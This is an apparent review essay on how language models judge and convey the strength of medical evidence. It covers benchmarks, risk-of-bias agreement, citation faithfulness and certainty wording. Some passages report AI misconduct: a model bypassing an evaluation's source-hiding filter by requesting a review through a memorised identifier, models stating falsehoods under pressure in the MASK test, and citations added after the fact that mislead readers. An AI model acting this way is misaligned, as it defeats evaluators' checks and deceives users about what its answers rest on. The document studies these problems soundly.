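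The models were at some disadvantage in the comparison with the reviewers because they had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest. Abstracts often don't mention missing data or a lack of blinding, which would make a reviewer suspicious. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so 62% is a poor guide to what the best current model would score.

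Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a newer, harder test in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turning Cochrane reviews into more than 9,000 questions. The system has to search the web and write its own conclusion while a filter hides the Cochrane reviews. Another model splits that conclusion into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of those facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the system's conclusion covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A conclusion with ten facts, five supported and one contradicted, has a precision of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers three of the review's ten facts, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.36.

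The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an average F1 of 0.337. This score combines searching, summarising and judging, so we can't tell how much of the low score comes from judging the evidence. It also penalises true facts that the review doesn't mention. The two medical experts who checked the scoring agreed with each other on only 69% of the precision labels.

All the systems did better without the filter, by 0.02 to 0.17. Jung and colleagues had to fix the filter after DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around it by using a memorised identifier to request a review from a medical database. The better results without the filter are encouraging for a curated tool, because its collection can include the review.

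### Grading a claim without its studies

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-5 about 8,533 Cochrane reviews without showing it any of them, so the test mainly measured memory. GPT-5 gave the right answer (yes, no or not enough evidence) to 67.8% of the questions but chose the right one of five labels for the quality of the evidence only 38.8% of the time. The answer key is also rough, because GPT-4o wrote it from the abstracts and gave each review a single label, although some reviews, such as Cochrane's on zinc, need at least two.

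GPT-5 did worst on questions where the reviewers had found too little evidence. It correctly answered "not enough evidence" to 37% of these questions, and it was right 30% of the time when it gave that answer. Wang and Chen's figures imply that GPT-5 gave it about 1,300 times, although it was correct for only 1,054 questions, which conflicts with their conclusion that the model underuses it. Since most of these answers were wrong, telling the model to be more cautious in general wouldn't help much.

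Wang and Chen also collected model ratings, from 1 to 5, of the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations. The ratings were in roughly the right order but very close together. Recommendations with the strongest evidence averaged 4.1 to 4.2, and those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. A reader who saw only a rating of 3.7 would be unlikely to guess that the recommendation could be based on expert opinion.

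A model might hold better information about the strength of evidence than it reports. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested this in 22 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 20,611 short medical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low. Tayebi Arasteh ran each claim through a model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last word. Tayebi Arasteh then trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on some of the claims to predict the grade from the activations, and tested it on 3,093 others. Separately, the researcher asked each model to state the grade.

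The classifier's median AUROC was 0.718, calculated for each grade against the other three and then averaged. The models' stated grades barely correlated with the true grades. The rank correlation was −0.03 with no examples and 0.08 with eight, compared with 0.34 for the classifier. Without examples, six of the 22 models couldn't produce usable grades.

Tayebi Arasteh's controls suggest that the models fail to judge how strong the evidence is, not just to report it.

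| Information the classifier used | Claims used to test it | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, with the training grades shuffled | Same mix of sources | 0.448 |
| Activations | Same mix of sources | 0.718 |
| Words and word fragments in the claim | Same mix of sources | 0.789 |
| Activations | A single source | 0.599 |
| Activations | Medical topics left out of training | 0.580 |
| Activations | A grading scheme left out of training | 0.520 |

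A classifier that used only the wording of the claims did better than one that used the activations of any of the 22 models, and adding activations to the wording didn't improve it. The activations therefore seem to reflect vocabulary more than an understanding of the evidence. If someone rewrote a weak claim in the style of an official recommendation, such a classifier would probably rate it as strong. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two grading schemes and tested it on a third, it did little better than guessing. A grasp of evidence strength should have carried over at least partly, because all the schemes try to measure something similar.

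One control did favour the models. In a set of claims with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the activation pattern that predicted the grade didn't predict truth. So the classifier wasn't just detecting true statements, although this set covered only two of the four grades.

The labels are a bigger problem. Of the 20,611 claims, 19,870 are findings from single trials in Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database. Their grades come from the database's risk-of-bias score, which was split into bands, and no panel rated a body of evidence for them. About three-quarters of the claims labeled "high" come from the catalogue of medical reversals by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. These claims are labeled high because the practices were once standard, even where little evidence supported them.

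The models therefore had to guess how rigorous a trial was from one sentence about its result, which a professional reviewer would also struggle to do. The study is good evidence that users should ignore a grade that a model attaches to a bare claim, but it doesn't show how well a model would grade evidence after reading the underlying trials.

Always answering "low" would have been more accurate than either the classifier or the models' stated grades, because 48.5% of the test claims were graded low. The classifier got 47% of the grades right, and the models' stated grades were right 22% of the time. Random guessing among the four grades would get 25%.

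### Rating bias and certainty from the papers

A model that can read the papers can attempt the work that reviewers do. Reviewers start by assessing each trial's risk of bias, usually with a standard tool from Cochrane. The older version of the tool has seven parts. The 2019 version covers randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. With either version, reviewers rate the risk as low, high or something in between.

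Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave ChatGPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials and compared its ratings on the older tool with those in Cochrane reviews. They agreed on 38 trials, or 50.7%. That figure means little alone, because the reviewers had rated 53 of the trials high risk, and answering "high" every time would have matched 71%. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

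$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both raters assigned their ratings at random but used each rating as often as they actually did. With *p*<sub>e</sub> at 0.371, kappa is (0.507 − 0.371)/(1 − 0.371), or about 0.22. A rater who always answered "high" would get a kappa of zero. ChatGPT-4o did better on randomisation alone, with a kappa of 0.54, probably because methods sections usually describe how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

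*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on the full texts of 200 trials. The models' agreement with the reviewers, measured by kappa, was between 0.27 and 0.39 on the older risk-of-bias tool and between 0.06 and 0.13 on the newer one. For the newer tool, all four models' 95% intervals include zero, so chance could explain the agreement.

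Human reviewers also struggle with the newer tool. Nyrhi and colleagues cite typical kappas of 0.15 to 0.20 between trained reviewers, so the models did not do much worse. We also can't tell from a low kappa whether the model or the reviewer was wrong. The models' inconsistency is easier to interpret. When the researchers repeated the assessments in new sessions, each model's two sets of ratings on the newer tool agreed with a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.52, so a user who asks twice could get different ratings of the same trial.

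The models also made different kinds of mistakes. On the newer tool, three of the four found at least some concerns in most trials, including many that the reviewers considered sound. Gemini Flash 2.0, however, rated only 5% of the high-risk trials as high risk. In the study by Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o was too lenient and rated 25 of the 53 high-risk trials as lower risk. Models in MedEvidence were also too trusting, although other models of about the same age found too many flaws when they filled in a checklist. So a developer can't assume that a model that lists a trial's flaws will take them into account in its conclusion.

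Models seem to do better when the assessment is split into smaller questions. The newer tool has a set of factual questions, such as whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received the treatment, and fixed rules that turn the answers into a rating. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched experienced reviewers on 83% of these questions but often did not follow the rules when it gave a rating. In a group of 20 trials, the overall rating agreed with Cochrane's for 70% when the model chose it and for 90% when the researchers applied the rules to the model's answers. Cochrane had rated all 20 trials high risk, so the 90% is not impressive in itself, but the improvement suggests that ordinary software should apply the rules.

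Newer models still do worse on questions that need judgement than on routine items. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items but less on complex questions about methods. The study used a checklist of what a paper should report, and applying one is easier than judging bias.

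A full GRADE rating also covers the other four reasons for rating down evidence. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 questions from NICE's eye-care guidelines. Working alone, a system based on GPT-4.1 matched 69% of NICE's certainty ratings and 70% of its risk-of-bias judgements. It had particular trouble noticing missing information. For example, if a trial report contained the word "sealed", the system often assumed that the researchers had properly hidden the next treatment assignment from the staff enrolling patients. Experts noticed that the report didn't explain how they had done this and treated the omission as a possible source of bias.

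These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the kappas or with the reliability scores for human GRADE raters. If NICE rated most of the evidence low or very low, a system could reach a fairly high percentage by rarely giving any other rating.

### Overstatement in abstracts and summaries

A model may also start from a source that overstates its findings. Many tools retrieve abstracts because publishers charge for the full text, and an abstract has little room for caveats.

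Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The papers came from eight journals published by MDPI. In six of the journals, including one on healthcare, the claims were weaker in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusion. In the other two, which covered the humanities and the social sciences, the claims were about equally strong in all three sections.

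Thelwall deliberately used a model as the judge, to test how strong a claim looks to a model. But Thelwall didn't ask the model to write answers from abstracts alone, so the study identifies a risk but doesn't measure how often users receive overstated answers. It also covers only one model and one publisher.

A summary can add to the overstatement by making a finding broader than the evidence. For example, if a review covers trials of steroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital, "Steroids reduce deaths from pneumonia" is shorter and easier to read than an accurate summary, but it also includes people who caught pneumonia in hospital. The trials are only indirect evidence for those patients, so the rating could be lower. If the tool prints the broad sentence next to the original rating, the rating no longer applies to the claim, even though both came from the same review.

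This kind of error is hard to catch with a test only for false statements, because the broad sentence might be true and the review does support part of it. A checker would have to compare the patients, treatment, outcome and size of effect in the sentence with those the reviewers rated.

### Getting a sound rating into the answer

The safest method is to keep human ratings unchanged. A developer can store each one in a record with the claim, the patients, the outcome, the reasons for rating the evidence down, the grading scheme and the date. The model picks the record that fits the question and writes the explanation, while ordinary software copies the rating into the answer. The model then can't change "low" to "moderate", but it can still pick the wrong record.

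Wang and Chen's results support looking for an existing review first. They retested GPT-5 on questions it had answered wrongly. It got 79% right when given the abstract of the original Cochrane review, 23% with up to three other relevant abstracts from PubMed, and 10% with a random abstract. The answer key came from the same Cochrane abstracts, so the 79% mostly shows that GPT-5 can read a stated conclusion, which is the skill that matters for a tool that passes on published conclusions and ratings.

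Where no rating exists, models can produce one for experts to check. In GUIDE, two AI agents rate the evidence separately, and a third program compares the results and sends disagreements to a specialist, who can also change any other rating. With this arrangement, agreement with NICE's ratings rose from 69% to 86% for certainty and from 70% to 83% for risk of bias. The specialist spent about five minutes on each guideline question. On 20 questions from four other areas of medicine, 82% of the certainty ratings matched.

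The specialist may not deserve all the credit, because the version without experts also lacked the second agent and the program that compares results. If both agents make the same mistake, such as misreading "sealed", no alert reaches the specialist. When GUIDE extracted data from the eye studies, all the remaining errors were missing numbers that had triggered no alert. Such omissions made up only 2% of the items there but 19% in the other four areas.

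Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to update NICE's 2017 advice on lenses that let people see both near and far after cataract surgery. The update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of expert time, while a separate group working without AI took 23 days. Both groups replaced "do not offer" with advice to consider the lenses, and their certainty ratings were broadly similar. Fifteen outside eye experts, who didn't know which version was which, scored the GUIDE version 3.7 out of 5 on average, the human version 3.9 and the old advice 1.5. At this speed, experts could realistically check updates to a collection, but 65 minutes is far too long for a user waiting for an answer.

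A cheaper safeguard is a separate classifier that flags weak claims before the user sees them. Tayebi Arasteh trained one on a model's activations to separate low and very low grades from the rest, and its median AUROC was 0.692. A classifier that reads only the text does about as well, so a developer could add one to a closed model. The classifier's probabilities are of little use, though. About 73% of the test claims were weak, so giving every claim a 73% chance of being weak would have a Brier score of just under 0.20, which is better than the classifier's scores of 0.2 to 0.3. A developer could still use its ranking to decide which claims an expert should check first, but only for claims like those in the training data, because the signal didn't carry over to other grading schemes.

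Developers can also train the model to express doubt where it belongs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, did this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. For each medical conversation in the training data, one model writes a rubric, using similar cases with expert-written criteria as examples. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total of their weights:

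$$R = \sum_j w_j\,m_j$$

Here *m*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*<sub>j</sub> is positive for good behaviour and negative for unsafe or misleading behaviour.

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 28,000 conversations and tested it on the hard part of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with expert-written criteria. Its score for hedging, or how a model handles uncertainty, rose from 12.2 to 43.8 out of 100. Accuracy rose from 24.1 to 38.1, but communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1. The gains may be smaller on other tests, because the training rubrics were modelled on criteria from the rest of HealthBench. A doctor who reviewed 60 cases judged 91% of the generated criteria clinically meaningful.

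ORBIT rewards good behaviour in a consultation, such as asking for missing information, but its rubrics don't refer to evidence ratings. A developer of a curated tool could add criteria based on published ratings. An answer about zinc might gain five points for making clear that the evidence is weak and lose five for presenting the benefit as settled. The training data would also need well-supported claims, because a model trained only on weakly supported ones could earn full marks by always hedging. An answer about Shanchol's protection against cholera after five years, for example, might gain five points for stating the finding plainly and lose five for needless doubt. Across these two examples, a model that follows the ratings would score ten, while one that always hedges or never hedges would score zero.

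## Whether citations show what an answer rests on

A curated tool usually prints a link to the review beside its answer. People tend to think graded sources make a model honest largely because of these links, since anyone can follow one and check. A citation deserves that trust only if it meets four conditions:

1. The source exists.
2. It supports the statement.
3. It supports the statement as strongly as the tool words it.
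4. The model relied on it when writing the statement.

A reader with enough time and journal access can check the first three, but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model relied on the review. A model that answered from training and then found the review can produce the same words and link as a model that used the review to reach its answer.

### Real sources and unsupported statements

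OpenEvidence, a search engine for clinicians, rarely if ever invents its sources. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 standard prompts. The study confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but it didn't test whether the references supported the answers.

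Other systems do invent references. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems that write medical research papers and found hallucination rates between 2.9% and 36.8%. Developers can mostly prevent this by letting a tool link only to documents it has retrieved. Without that restriction, a model may cite sources it didn't retrieve, as GPT-4o sometimes did in the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues.

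Support is harder to measure because someone has to compare each statement with its source. Wu and colleagues did this for medical answers in 2025 with a test called SourceCheckup. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, they found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported by their sources, even when the models used retrieval.

An early study of ChatGPT, *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool*, checked 30 references in answers about prostate cancer. Two didn't exist. In four of the answers, one or two citations did not directly support the text, so between four and eight of the 30 were weak. Only three answers attached references to individual statements. The others listed them at the end, so readers had to work out which source went with which statement. The model is long out of date and the sample is tiny, so these figures are mainly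 of historical interest.

Audits can also produce very different numbers from the same answers, depending on whether they count supported statements or fully supported answers. If sources support 90% of a tool's statements, each answer contains ten statements, and errors are independent, about 35% of answers are fully supported (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would make that share higher.

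Counting only the citations can make a tool look better than it is. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The response has citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which add nothing, but none for "three months", the answer to the question. An auditor therefore needs to count how many important statements have support as well as how many citations provide it.

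One possible remedy is to split an answer into single facts and check each one separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes this for medical systems that use retrieval.

### A supported statement that is too strong

Suppose a tool writes, "Two doses of Shanchol prevent 64% of cholera cases over two years," and links to the Cochrane review by Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues. The review exists and reports a 64% reduction at two years, so the citation meets the first two conditions. But the review rates the evidence as moderate certainty and gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 84%. The tool's sentence omits this uncertainty, so it makes a stronger claim than the review supports.

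A better sentence would be, "Two doses of Shanchol probably prevent about 64% of cholera cases over two years, but the figure could be as low as 19% or as high as 84%." The doubt is mainly about the size of the effect, so the hedge should be attached to the number. A vaguer answer, such as "Shanchol might help against cholera", would understate the evidence.

An automatic checker could easily miss the overstatement. Wallat and colleagues note that researchers usually check support with natural language inference, which uses a classifier to test whether one text implies another. The review's estimate seems to imply the flat sentence. To catch the overstatement, the checker would have to find the rating and the interval and compare them with the sentence's wording.

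A correctly worded statement may still rest on a source that doesn't suit the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends checking whether a source is adequate for the user's situation, including its age, study design and population. Trials in adults might fully support a sentence about a drug's benefits but be a poor basis for a parent deciding whether to give it to a baby.

### How a citation can come after the answer

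A model might have learned from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state it, and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. The Berlin citation fails the last requirement, although the reader sees a correct answer with a good source. A model that matches words could also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

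Some systems write an answer first and then search for matching documents to cite. Others retrieve documents before writing but use a separate search to find the citations. In both designs, the citations don't show what the model used to write the answer.

A model can also cite sources as it writes, which makes a faithful citation possible. But the citation usually comes at the end of a sentence, so the model chooses the source after writing the sentence. The standard template for Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, has the model write an answer without citations and then another with them.

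Another option is to choose the evidence before the model writes its answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, which deals with questions about patients' hospital notes, compared several ways of prompting a model to cite. One gave the model a specified set of sentences and had it write the answer from those. A curated tool could do the same with passages from a review. The answer would then be more likely to rest on those passages, but the model can still add things from training.

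### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+ questions that people had asked and that Wikipedia can answer, with five passages per question. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another passage, and asked again. If the model cites the passages it used, adding the phrase to another passage shouldn't make the model cite that passage.

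When the phrase reappeared in an answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with no planted phrase. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited all of these passages, because the researchers had selected ones it already cited. After planting, it cited between 79% and 90% of them somewhere in the new answer, so this high rate does not show that planting caused the citations.

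Relevant but uncited passages don't have this problem. Removing the planted phrase restores the original input, which produces the original answer, so the control rate is zero. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the input.

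They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant passage containing planted words.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
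| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding right answers didn't make the citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is still possible. The results may not hold when agents choose their own evidence, because Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same passages and switched off the agents' searches.

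The rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models and phrases. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every answer, whether or not the planted phrase reappeared.

Neither study measures the overall share of citations that models add after answering. The test misses a model that answers from training and then carefully finds the best match, because that model will keep citing the real source. The test can also be too harsh. In a passage about the Joker, the words "Heath Ledger plays the" are slight evidence, and a model that cites the passage may have got its answer there.

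### Changing the source

A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the cited document. If the model relied on the document, its answer should change too, or it should turn to other evidence. Han and colleagues swapped documents in this way, though their experiment wasn't designed to test citations. Accuracy fell from 91.6% with a correct document to 42.5% with a wrong one, so the answer must have changed on at least 49% of questions. This is strong evidence that the models often relied on the documents.

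The same figures imply that, on at least 34% of questions, the models were right whichever document they were given (0.916 + 0.425 − 1 = 0.341). On these questions, a link to the correct document would have supported the answer, but the models would have given the same answer if the document had contradicted it.

This doesn't prove that the models ignored the correct document. A model may remember an answer and also use the document to confirm it, as someone who remembers a phone number may still look it up. Both the memory and the document then support the answer. A test that removes or reverses the source can't easily distinguish this case from a citation added for show. But the test is still useful because it shows that the tool might keep giving the same answer if the journal retracted the source.

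An answer that relies heavily on a source can still be bad. The models that accepted Mo and colleagues' altered trial reports can't have learnt from training that bowling balls treat disease, so they must have relied on the reports, and a citation to them would have been faithful.

A developer could test graded evidence by changing only the rating. The tool would answer once with the zinc review's real "low" rating and once with a false "high", and the developer would compare the wording and the model's confidence. If neither changed, the rating had no influence on the answer, even if the tool printed it correctly. None of these experiments included this test.

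### Company standards on belief and authority

A model can meet all four citation conditions and still believe something other than what it tells the user. The MASK test checks for this by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on the test but not more honest. The results date from March 2025, so they don't indicate how honest current models are.

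One of the test's six categories resembles the setup of a curated tool. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), this category gives the model specific facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something false. A supplement seller could do much the same by giving a tool the Cochrane zinc review and instructing it to call the benefit proven.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude would probably break this last rule if it answered from training and then added a citation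 that led readers to think the answer came from the source.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on sources. For factual questions, it asks the model to focus on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. It also forbids concealing relevant facts to steer the user. An August 2026 update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

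The two standards usually lead to the same answer, because the official position usually has the strongest support. They could diverge when a model has good reason to think an official body is wrong. Anthropic directly addresses this case and favours the model's own judgement. Under OpenAI's October wording, the answer depends largely on whether "strongest scientific support" means the official view or the best reading of the latest evidence. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so neither is evidence of how the models behave.

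### When the model disagrees with the grade

A low rating and a confident model can be compatible, but they conflict when the model treats the rating as mistaken or out of date. Suppose a large, well-run trial appeared after the zinc review's May 2023 search and found no benefit. The trial and the 25% below are invented.

| Approach | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Defer to the grade | "Cochrane's reviewers found that zinc may shorten colds by about two days (low certainty)." |
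| Give only the model's estimate | "Zinc probably doesn't shorten colds. I'd put the chance that it does at 25%." |
| Report both | "Cochrane's 2024 review found that zinc may shorten colds by about two days (low certainty). A large trial since then found no benefit. I'd put the chance of a benefit at 25%, which is my figure and not Cochrane's." |

The first answer contains no false statement, since it reports what the reviewers found. MASK wouldn't count it as a lie, because a model can believe that zinc doesn't work and still know what Cochrane concluded. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. The same defence could apply to a tool that plainly presents itself as a guide to Cochrane's ratings.

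But someone who asks "does zinc work?" wants to know whether zinc works. If the tool has information about the new trial and leaves it out, the user will probably think there is nothing more to know. The answer would then mislead by omission, even if its citation were perfect. The constitution also calls for care when answering a question within a framework could lead to harm, and gives alternative medicine as an example.

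The best case for deferring to a published grade is that people can check it. Named reviewers read the full papers, recorded their reasons and can be challenged, while a model's estimate may change from one conversation to the next. Models also grade claims poorly when they can't see the studies. Because one model talks to so many people, a mistake in its private estimate could mislead all of them in the same way.

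On the other hand, the user usually wants to know how likely the claim is to be true, and only the model's estimate gives them that. The estimate can also reflect newer trials. A model with good reasons to doubt the old guidelines on compression stockings after a stroke would have helped patients by saying so.

Whether the model's estimate improves on the grade depends on its calibration. Suppose again that 60% of low-rated claims are true, and that a model can sort them into two equal groups, with 80% true in one and 40% true in the other.

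| Stated probabilities for the two groups | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 60% and 60% (the grade alone) | 0.24 |
| 80% and 40% (calibrated) | 0.20 |
| 95% and 10% (too extreme) | 0.26 |

The model in the bottom row has information that the grade doesn't capture, but it overstates its confidence so much that users would do better with the grade alone. This is a realistic worry because researchers have found overconfidence in models.

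Reporting both shows the user that the judgements differ and who made each one. It comes closest to satisfying both companies' standards, since it gives the best-supported published position without hiding the model's own view. The main risk is that users will trust the model's number too much because it appears beside the Cochrane label. The answer is also longer, and users may not know what to do with two conflicting judgements.

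Reporting both is probably the best default where the developer has tested the model's estimates against later outcomes. Without such a test, the tool can give the rating and mention the newer trial, but should leave out the 25%. The developer should also ask for the estimate with the rating hidden, because a model that has just read "low certainty" may turn those words into a number, and the user would then see the same opinion twice.

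## Conveying the strength of evidence to readers

Even when a curated tool finds the right review, copies its rating and cites it faithfully, the reader can still misjudge how strong the evidence is. Reviewers and guideline panels faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they have standard wording for describing the strength of evidence.

### Standard wording and symbols

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives reviewers sentence templates that combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. The verb phrase gives the size ("reduces slightly", "results in a large reduction") and a qualifier gives the certainty. The table applies the templates to zinc and keeps the effect at two days, though Cochrane's actual certainty rating is low.

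| Certainty of evidence | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| High | Zinc shortens colds by about two days. |
| Moderate | Zinc probably shortens colds by about two days. |
| Low | Zinc may shorten colds by about two days. |
| Very low | Zinc may shorten colds by about two days, but the evidence is very uncertain. |

The templates state high-certainty findings without a qualifier. If a tool drops the "may" from a low-certainty finding, readers who know the templates will therefore think the evidence was graded two levels higher than it was.

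Santesso and colleagues tested the wording in workshops and in a survey of 110 people. At least half of the respondents they counted rejected "likely", "appears" and "suggests" as words for low certainty. Some thought "appears" sounded supernatural, and others pointed out that "may" could equally mean "may not". The researchers had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable, but their final list keeps "suggests", which 57% had rejected, along with "may". Most respondents were specialists in review or guideline methods, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. The survey therefore shows what experts are willing to write, which may differ from what the public understands.

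Reviews also present their ratings in a "summary of findings" table. *How to present an informative summary of findings table for systematic reviews* (Hilgart, Miles and Chase, 2024) explains that the table covers the most important comparisons and outcomes and gives a certainty rating for each outcome. GRADE's symbol for the rating is a row of four circles, with more marked when certainty is higher.

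Akl, Maroun and colleagues (2007), in *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations*, compared symbols with numbers and letters in a randomised trial of 84 people at a community health education programme. 74% understood the symbols for the strength of a recommendation, and 14% understood the numbers. For the quality of the evidence, 91% understood the symbols and 95% understood the letters, which people found easier. Letters are therefore a reasonable choice for showing the quality of evidence, as long as the tool names the scheme.

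Patients can misunderstand icons for recommendations. Some patients in *Perceptions and Attitudes of People With Cancer and Diabetes Towards Patient Guidelines* thought a strong recommendation meant their illness was severe. Icons that contained a few words of explanation worked better in a Scottish guideline for patients, according to *Improving the user experience of patient versions of clinical guidelines*.

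Health care professionals also have trouble interpreting strength labels, especially the word "weak". In *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, some participants thought a weak recommendation was a failure or no better than a random one. Adding a sentence of explanation didn't help. The researchers then tried a filled circle for "strong" and a faded one for "weak", but most participants thought the circles were bullet points or found them confusing or unnecessary.

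### Turning words into numbers

*Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries. Respondents ranked the claims that a drug "causes" longer life expectancy, "is associated with" it, or "could" improve it. Journal editors have proposed "associated with" for non-randomised studies, but only 49% of respondents ranked it below "causes", compared with 87% for "could". A model that copies "is associated with" from an abstract repeats the researchers' caveat accurately, but about half of these readers would miss it.

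The respondents also estimated how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat under different recommendations. For a strong recommendation in favour, the average was 88, with a standard deviation of 14. For a weak one, it was 46, with a standard deviation of 25, and a quarter of respondents felt unable to answer. Some of this spread is appropriate, because a weak recommendation means that the best choice varies between patients, and the survey didn't name a treatment. But a tool that shows only "weak recommendation" doesn't tell its users what the choice depends on.

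*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people differ widely in how they interpret the same probability words, and that expert panels' interpretations often don't match the public's.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines the words it uses to convey uncertainty. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale for confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Confidence in this sense is therefore close to GRADE's certainty of evidence, rather than the probability that a statement is true.

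The panel needs both scales because, with only one, statements based on very different amounts of evidence could look identical. For example, someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has good evidence for that figure.

The drawback is that readers have to learn two scales and keep them apart. "About as likely as not (high confidence)" could easily look like a contradiction to someone who doesn't know that the two phrases measure different things. Readers who haven't seen the definitions will also interpret "likely" in their own way, so it helps to print the percentage next to the word.

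GRADE makes this worse for a tool that covers several fields, because its templates also use "likely" as an alternative to "probably" for moderate certainty. The word has a numerical range in climate reports but not in Cochrane reviews, since a GRADE rating is not a probability. The tool would have to translate one of the two uses before including both in the same answer.

### What readers do with a quality label

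*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on whether people respond to evidence ratings. US adults saw an infographic in which eye protection cut the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. Only the evidence label and some details of the presentation varied. The original infographic, published by the *Lancet*, rated the evidence low.

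The first experiment, with 949 people, compared "low" with "high". The low label reduced trust in the information, the perceived effectiveness of eye protection and people's intention to wear it. It made no difference to these results whether the label referred to the "quality" or the "certainty" of the evidence. The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version with no label. These are its average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

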